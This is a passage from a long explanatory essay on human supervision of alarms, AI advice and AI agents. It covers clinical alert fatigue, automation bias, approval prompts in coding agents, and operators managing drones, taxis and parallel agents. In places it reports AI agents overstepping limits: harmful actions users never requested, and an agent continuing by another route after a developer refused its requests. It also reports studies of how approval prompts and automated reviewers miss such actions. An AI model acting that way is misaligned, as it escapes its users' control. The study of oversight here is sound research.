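Some warnings appear when the doctor can do nothing useful in response. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant for doctors admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record.

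Even if doctors ignore many valuable warnings, we might expect hospitals with warnings to do better than those without. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, looked for such a benefit in eight studies covering 43,413 patients. The warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions or deaths. This supports the view that many overrides do little harm, but the support is limited because the estimate for harmful interactions is compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase. The studies also tested warnings as doctors used them, so they can't show what would happen if doctors complied more often.

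Doctors can be selective even with a single type of warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. They accepted 96% when the patient had not taken such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. General distrust of the software cannot explain that gap. Doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could take it again, or they may have been renewing prescriptions.

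*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding alerts can become automatic, so that doctors overlook the ones that matter. Doctors are justified in following few alerts when the average alert has little value, but not in dismissing a serious one unread.

### Better alarms

Letting people check alarms against the raw data is the best-tested remedy for the cry-wolf effect. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students inspect a container before deciding. The inspection took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most alarms, and 98% of their decisions about them were correct.

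But students filled fewer orders when they could check alarms, about 61 per session in the three groups where at most half the alarms were true, compared with 75 when checking was impossible. When 10% of alarms were true, checking one earned an average of only 0.4 points more than ignoring it, while a completed order earned 1.5 points. Students were more willing to act on alarms without checking when 90% were true than to ignore them without checking when 10% were true, although the chance of a mistake was the same. They apparently minded missing a fault more than acting on a false alarm, even though both counted the same in the scoring.

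Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference in a third experiment, but adding another task in a fourth had a much larger effect. With the extra task, students ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, and three of the twelve in that group ignored over 90%. Manzey and colleagues suggest that busy people trust the alarm system more. A simpler explanation is that they had less time to check. Access to raw data will therefore help least when the supervisor is busiest, which may be when many alarms go off together.

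Another remedy is a likelihood alarm, which indicates how probable a fault is instead of only whether a measurement has crossed one threshold. The detector in the table could give a red alarm above its strictest threshold and an amber one between that and the 1% setting. About 89% of red alarms would be true, compared with fewer than 2% of amber ones. The detector would be no better, but the supervisor could distinguish between alarms that would otherwise share a single signal that is true 9% of the time. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that likelihood alarms considerably improve decisions when people have no other information. Hospitals similarly sort warnings by severity, though a severe interaction is not necessarily a likely one.

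Designers can also reduce the number of alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) describes a medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 warnings per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of warnings by 75%, and doctors accepted them more readily. If the redesign removed only insignificant warnings, the significant share would have risen from 8% to about a third.

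Raising a threshold is riskier because it also silences some true alarms, but people may still deal with more faults overall. With the detector in the table, a supervisor who acts on alarms in proportion to how often they are true would act on 9% of them at the 1% setting, and so deal with about 9% of all faults. At the strictest setting, the detector misses nearly a fifth of faults, but the same supervisor would act on 89% of alarms and deal with about 74% of all faults. A supervisor who responds to every alarm would deal with more faults at the lower threshold, so the best setting depends on how people respond.

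Too many alarms may even lead people to bypass the system. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found that institutions with more alerts used the pumps' built-in dose limits somewhat less. The correlation was weak (−0.24) and does not show which caused the other. A nurse who bypasses the limits misses the rare useful warnings as well as the false ones.

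Evidence for these changes in hospitals is still limited. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), single-site studies have shown that hospitals can rank warnings by severity, ask doctors to justify overriding serious ones, or use machine learning to suppress warnings that doctors are likely to reject. Using machine learning this way could be dangerous, because software that learns from habitual overrides may suppress warnings that doctors were wrong to reject.

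Manzey and colleagues recommend a binding rule to respond to every alarm, however often it is false, when nobody can check it and a miss would be disastrous. They also suggest automating the response when more than half of alarms are true, since people would comply with nearly all of them anyway. Automating makes sense if acting on a false alarm does little harm. But if acting on one would shut down a power station, it may still be worth keeping a person who occasionally has other reasons to doubt the alarm.

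## Recommendations and requests for approval

An alarm indicates that something may be wrong, while a recommendation also suggests what to do about it. Sometimes the machine advises and the person acts, as when a chatbot suggests an answer to a medical question. In other cases, the machine requests approval to act itself, as when a coding agent asks to run a command.

Someone who asks for a recommendation has a question to answer, so rejecting the advice means thinking the question through. A request for approval, by contrast, interrupts someone who wants the work to continue. They can approve it with one keystroke, whereas refusing delays the task, and the request often concerns a step they would never have thought about.

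### Why acceptance rates mislead

In both cases the person should accept good proposals and refuse bad ones. The share of proposals a person accepts is a poor measure of how well they do this. Suppose a machine makes 100 proposals, 10 of them bad, and three supervisors each accept 90.

| Supervisor | Good proposals accepted (of 90) | Bad proposals accepted (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Right decisions |
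|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells good from bad perfectly | 90 | 0 | 90% | 100 |
| Accepts at random | 81 | 9 | 90% | 82 |
| Misjudges every bad proposal | 80 | 10 | 90% | 80 |

We need two acceptance rates, one for good proposals and one for bad. The sensitivity measure d′, which also describes how well an alarm separates faults from normal readings, can combine them as z(good accepted) − z(bad accepted). It is zero for someone who accepts at random, however often they accept.

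Researchers who study AI advice call the standard "appropriate reliance", though their term concerns accepting advice rather than leaving a whole task to a machine. The definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The paper also warns that agreement with an AI reveals little about the AI's influence, because the person may already have held the same view. Experimenters can check for influence by asking people for an answer before and after the advice.

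### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people's tendency to follow automated recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves, which they called automation bias. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report on this work for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

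Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. Those with the aid relied on its silence as a sign that nothing had happened. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid was not. Only one person followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

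The aid announced 94% of events, but its users put the figure at about 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. They still obeyed most of its wrong instructions, so excessive trust does not explain their obedience well. Perhaps they were busy, since the joystick needed constant attention and checking a gauge meant looking away from the target.

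The aid was still worth having, since its users responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. Automation bias is a pattern of errors, and a group that shows it can still do better than a group with no automation.

The same pattern appears with language models. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who could consult an AI on medical questions checked facts less often and did worse than people without one.

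### Aversion and appreciation

People can also reject good advice. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

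Differences in what people had seen and what they were comparing explain much of the conflict between Dietvorst's and Logg's findings. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's generally had no record to judge by. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people compared an algorithm's estimate with their own instead of another person's. It was also weaker among people with forecasting expertise. Self-confidence probably matters here, as it does in the choice between automatic and manual control.

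Recent experiments with language models support this account and add a condition. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 hard questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Before the last question, it had always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

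When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adopted the adviser's answer 67% of the time if the adviser had been reliable and 21% if it had not. Without that feedback, they adopted the unreliable adviser's answer no less often than the reliable one's (48% against 38%). Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In the one experiment that compared language models with human advisers, participants followed the models more often (83% against 65%).

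People seem to develop an aversion to an automated adviser only after they notice an error. Someone who accepts a wrong answer without checking never sees the error, so automation bias can protect a bad adviser's reputation. This would explain how over-acceptance and aversion can both be common. People who ask an AI about something they don't know are also less able to notice its mistakes.

Even feedback did not make people very wary. The last question in the first experiment was one the participant had been especially unsure about. On that question, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded people 61% of the time, compared with the 40% Jones and colleagues expected from chance. Unlike most AI systems, these advisers were trying to persuade, and the participants in that experiment were psychology students with nothing at stake.

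### Explanations and first answers

If people accept wrong advice because they don't examine it, an explanation should help. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI that was right on 75% of the cars advised them using photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications.

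| Change to the advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Showing the two assessments separately | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Both changes made people follow the AI more, and neither made them noticeably better at spotting its errors. The d′ we calculate from these figures stays at around 0.3 throughout, which is close to guessing. The separate assessments did most harm when they agreed with each other. People then rejected only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw just the overall verdict, even though the experimenters had made agreement unrelated to whether the AI was right.

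Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plain advice to 66.9% with both additions, but a participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. When an AI is right more often than the person, almost anything that increases acceptance will raise accuracy, so a designer who measures only accuracy may mistakenly think that an explanation has helped people judge. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described the AI's reasoning without giving people any new evidence about the car.

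Giving people something they can check may work better than explanations alone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews experiments with language models in which explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In these experiments, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. The paper also describes a trial of three interventions, each of which reduced over-acceptance in at least some versions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Under some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the advice.

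Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so users may switch such a feature off if the product lets them.

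People who commit to an answer before seeing advice can still be swayed by it. Everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had already given an answer and a confidence rating, yet in the first experiment the advisers changed or won the final answer 79% of the time. People resisted more when they had been more confident. An early answer is probably most useful to someone who has a reason for it, because they can compare that reason with the advice.

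### Approving an agent's actions

Requests for permission are usually more frequent and less interesting than advice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate for commands does not by itself show that people approve without looking. If only one command in 1,000 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and users who refuse 3% would be refusing too many. The higher rejection rate for plans is more revealing, but it also has an innocent explanation. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and users often reject one to ask for a different approach. It also arrives before much work has been done, when changes are easy to make. A command such as a file search gives the user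 little to have an opinion about.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a bad request. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, so that it knew which request was bad. Approving the command had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). We can fill in the whole table using Anthropic's figures for the overlap between the two.

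| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Here, human approval added little as a backup to the automated check. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught six of them. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have required a prompt for every action.

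Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. The obvious explanation is habituation, similar to what happens with frequent false alarms, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

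The study is strong evidence that a stream of approval prompts is a poor safeguard, at least for people in the testers' position, but it is weaker evidence about developers at work. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and a command that deletes files is less alarming when nobody owns the files. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which might have made them more careful or more eager to finish.

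The standard also requires that safe commands not be refused. The experiment's results do not include the testers' refusal rate for safe commands, so we cannot compute the testers' d′. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test of the automated check on 10,000 actions from its staff's work, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The check also missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

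Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### How developers decide what to allow

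Survey answers give some idea of how developers handle agents' requests for approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Nearly everyone was more willing to let an agent read something than change it, and 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data.

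These rules are sensible for someone who can't examine everything, because they save attention for actions that could do lasting damage, which is roughly where checks are most valuable. But a rule about kinds of request works only if the person reads enough to recognise the kind, and a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

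Trust was one of several influences on whether people granted permission. In the survey, 57% were more likely to grant it if they trusted the tool or its maker, but 82% were more likely to in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do little harm. Interviewees also approved requests because of deadlines. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Software that learns from such approvals would be learning from decisions people made when tired.

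Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful when approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code does not cover the same risks as reviewing actions, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

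Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, and heavy users probably both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review, in ways that the adjustment did not capture.

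The developers' reasons for stepping in help explain why they reject so many plans. They intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they asked it to (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem to supervise an agent mainly to get the work they wanted, and they can use a plan to check whether they will get it.

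### Better prompts and standing rules

Reviewers cannot recognise some unsafe requests from the approval prompt alone. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks safe. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers a mix of requests that included some like this one. Half of the requests were unsafe, and each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

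| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

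Reviewers became better at telling the requests apart and did not just refuse more often. By my calculation from the two rates, d′ rises from 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the fullest interface.

Most of that gain came from giving them more information. The difference between the last two interfaces was small enough to be due to chance, although the last one was also quicker.

Better prompts take longer to review, however. A hundred decisions a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 with the fullest interface. The reviewers also expected trouble, since half the requests were unsafe. Even with the short description, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, where the testers had no reason to expect a dangerous command.

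A user could instead settle some decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions exceeded the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. Another decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, which included all seven. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

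The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve every action and 54% for the group with the automated reviewer. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Yan found no reliable difference between the groups in how much control people felt they had.

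It is unclear why people with rules approved more, but they may have felt that the rules already protected them. The experiment also shows that it can be hard to say which proposals are bad. In the group where every action needed approval, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 7 of the 34 let it announce their trip publicly. Some of what Yan counts as a failure to block may have been people accepting a useful suggestion.

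### Automated review by default

Many Claude Code users had already stopped reviewing each action. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Companies on its enterprise plan could still choose for themselves at first.

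Under this arrangement, the agent reads files and edits the project without asking. A separate model reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. Until then, the reviewing model approves actions in the user's place, though the user can still interrupt.

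The user still describes the task, judges the plan, limits what the agent may touch and inspects the result, which are decisions people seem to make with more care. Describing the task matters more than before because the reviewing model has to infer what the user has authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

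Users also need a way to specify what they are refusing. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had turned down several requests while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits. A user may object to one command or to everything that would achieve the same end, and a button that refuses one action gives them no way to indicate which.

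Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is reasonable if such reviews are rare enough to get careful attention. It is harder to follow when the automated check returns control to the user after blocking several actions in a row, because the user may not have been watching and must work out what the agent was trying to do.

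## One supervisor, many machines

Someone who runs several AI agents will often be busy with one when another needs attention. People who direct groups of drones or help driverless taxis remotely have the same problem. Each extra machine can add output, but it leaves less of the supervisor's time for the others.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator spends each time they attend to it, including time spent thinking. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use both to estimate how many robots one person can run.

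One of their examples is a robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. The user gives it a new direction and can ignore it until the next stop. If N is the neglect time and I the interaction time, each cycle lasts N + I and takes up I of the user's time. One robot therefore needs a share I / (N + I) of the user's attention, and the number of robots that would use up all of it is

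machines = (N + I) / I = N / I + 1

The "plus one" is the machine that the supervisor is attending to while the others run. With 60 seconds of neglect time and 15 of interaction time, one supervisor can handle five machines. The supervisor spends 15 seconds on each of the other four machines and gets back to the first just as it needs help.

Trust affects the estimate because supervisors choose when to return. Olsen and Goodrich observe that users who don't trust a robot step in much sooner. A distrustful supervisor who returns after 30 seconds can manage only three of these machines (30/15 + 1), while one who trusts them too much and returns after 120 seconds can manage nine. The table shows what the machines are doing at an average moment, if each interaction still takes 15 seconds.

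| Supervisor returns after | Machines handled | Receiving attention | Unattended and working acceptably | Unattended and failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 120 seconds | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A supervisor who trusts the machines too much takes on almost twice as many, but the number working does not increase. A manager who counted machines per person would see an improvement and miss the four that are failing. Those four only sit idle if they have stopped, but if they are still acting on a mistake, the damage grows until the supervisor returns, and fixing it may take longer than 15 seconds.

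Returning early does not always show distrust, however. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often noticed a robot wandering into a dead end before the robot detected a problem, while it was still performing well as measured by its speed towards the target. A long neglect time is not always an advantage either, because a designer can lengthen it just by making the robot drive more slowly.

The formula is also hard to test. Nobody can see when a supervisor starts thinking about a particular robot, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest calculating interaction time from the neglect time and the number of robots a person keeps active. Olsen and Wood take a similar approach in *Fan-out*. This is a reasonable way to compare two interfaces, but the same data can't then show that the formula is right.

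### Queues, switching and choosing

The five machines in the example need help at even intervals and keep the supervisor constantly busy, but real machines sometimes need help at the same time. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distributions that queueing textbooks usually assume, a machine waits about 19 seconds on average for its turn. An average of only 3.2 machines then work unattended at any moment, instead of 4. The supervisor is still idle a fifth of the time, because sometimes no machine needs help.

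Switching between machines takes time too. A supervisor who turns to another robot has to recall what it was doing, see where it is now and work out what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the main limit on how many robots a person can run, however capable the robots are. Switching also takes longer as the number of robots grows. If each machine beyond the first adds 2 seconds to every interaction in the example, the estimate drops from five machines to just under four.

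Either the supervisor or the system must also choose which machine the supervisor attends to next. The system can present the machines in strict rotation, which saves the supervisor the decision but may leave an urgent case until last. It can let the supervisor choose from a summary, which takes longer with more machines. Or it can pick the machine that seems to need help most, which works only as well as its measure of need. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a system that looks for lack of progress will keep presenting a robot with a broken wheel, although the best decision may be to abandon it.

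In 1980 Tulga and Sheridan had people continually choose which task to work on from a screen of tasks that differed in value, duration and deadline. They compared these choices with those of an optimal model. When tasks arrived too fast to complete them all, people planned less far ahead and dealt with whatever was most immediate. They also reported a lower workload then, presumably because they had given up planning. A supervisor's sense of being overloaded may therefore be a poor guide to when there are too many machines.

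### Four drones in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) If W is the time a machine waits before anyone attends to it, then

machines = N / (I + W) + 1

An average wait of 15 seconds would reduce the estimate in the example from five machines to three. The correction is rough because a machine in the queue waits while the supervisor works on another, so the same seconds can count twice.

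To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves, but the operators had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, which it did seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the operators had a table of times and targets. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

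| Why a drone waited | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The operator was working out and sending a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35.0 seconds |
| The operator had not noticed that it needed attention | 263.7 seconds |

The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these figures would not carry over to a real mission, but their relative size is more informative. Unnoticed needs accounted for 63% of waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so more free time alone would not have prevented these waits.

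Those waits were measured in people, but their effect on capacity was estimated with a model. Putting the waits into the formula reduced the estimated number of drones per person by between 36% and 67%, depending on the level of automation. The reduction was 36% even at the highest level, where operators had only to veto. The computer's advice could also make things worse. At the second-highest level, it highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes, and in the harder session operators spent so long perfecting the schedule that they overlooked the drones' immediate needs. With three people at each level, though, one or two unusual operators could have produced this result.

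There is no standard number of drones that one person can supervise. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which people controlled one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. They also cite studies in which performance deteriorated markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that limit, a supervisor should handle three of the machines in the original example, since a fourth would raise the workload to 80%.

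### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has far more vehicles per person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in mid-February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each, although some will have been parked. The figures may be out of date, since Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). Human Progress (2026) reports that regulators in China long required one remote operator for every three vehicles, and that the company Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025.

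Such high ratios are possible because the assistants don't watch the cars. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it contacts an assistant, and it may use or reject the answer. How long a car goes unattended therefore depends on how readily its designers set it to request help. The assistant's trust in the car has almost no effect.

We can't tell from Waymo's ratio how often its cars ask for help, although Human Progress takes it as evidence that they handle the vast majority of situations without any. Seventy people working round the clock supply about 42 million seconds of attention a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides a week, so up to 106 seconds are available for each ride. That is enough for three half-minute requests on every ride, but the staffing would also be compatible with almost no requests. The cars must be driving without help most of the time, since they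 travel about ten miles per ride.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the senator questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate neglect time or judge how much spare capacity the staff have.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars needed help at the same time. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an engineer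 and expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

A large team that shares one queue copes well with requests that coincide by chance, because somebody is usually free, but it copes badly when a single event causes many requests at once. If each car asked for help once an hour and an answer took 30 seconds, 3,000 cars would keep 25 people busy. If a power cut raised the rate to six requests an hour, the cars would need 150 people. The formula also assumes that the machines are independent. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. Assistants may then have to free the cars in a particular order, and answering requests as they arrive could leave the street jammed.

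A company can make delay less dangerous by having the vehicle do something safe while it waits. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that if a truck's request gets no answer, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This works only if the vehicle has somewhere safe to go.

The arrangement also depends on the car recognising that it needs help, which Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, counts among the main challenges for such vehicles. An assistant who receives no request takes the silence to mean that all is well, as an operator does with an alarm. A request for help doesn't guarantee safety either. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it incorrect information, according to the senator's office. The companies had assured the senator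 that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

### Running several AI agents

Developers run similar numbers of AI agents to the drone operators' numbers of drones. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers with extensive experience of running coding agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. The most each had tried was generally between three and eight, though one had sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. They typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, and often found later that one had stopped to ask a question that nobody had answered.

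A supervisor cannot read everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produce about 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an adult reads about five. A minute of output would take six to nine minutes to read. With these figures, the formula gives a capacity of barely more than one agent, so anyone who runs three must leave most of the output unread.

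Supervisors may also find it difficult to know how long they can safely leave an agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. In a half-hour task, the agents would go wrong after about five minutes and show no obvious sign of failure for another 20. Something flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs. An AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents go wrong. But it suggests that an agent's true neglect time may be much shorter than the time it appears to be working properly.

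Better displays help with part of the problem. Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a record of each session and highlights agents that need attention. They had 16 developers work on two projects, one with the tool and one without, for up to 20 minutes each.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
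| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The study is good evidence that people can keep more agents busy, but much weaker evidence that they can control them. The developers worked faster and felt able to supervise more agents, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest improvement. It also left out much of a supervisor's work, since nobody had to review the code or merge it into a shared project. Careful review would lengthen each interaction, so a developer might not be able to properly supervise any more agents than before.

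If the agents also ask for approval, their requests all take up the same person's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this using 125 possible actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes until the number of requests exceeded a set capacity. Each further request lowered the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then went ahead without review.

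Turan's model involved no human participants, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but those data don't establish the shape of the decline. The model shows how one agent's requests could make a reviewer worse at supervising another agent, even when their tasks are unrelated. An agent that sends 20 requests would not tire the simulated reviewer by itself, but with three such agents, the reviewer would have only a 30% chance of catching a dangerous action at the sixtieth request, whichever agent sent it.

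## Supervisor or teammate

Three agents that share one tired reviewer don't notice when the reviewer is busy or save minor questions for later, as a considerate colleague would. Some researchers conclude that designers should build such machines as teammates instead of supervised tools, while others think the word "teammate" is itself a hazard. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to be people's partners and Douglas Engelbart wanted them to extend what a person can do.

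### Four conditions for teamwork

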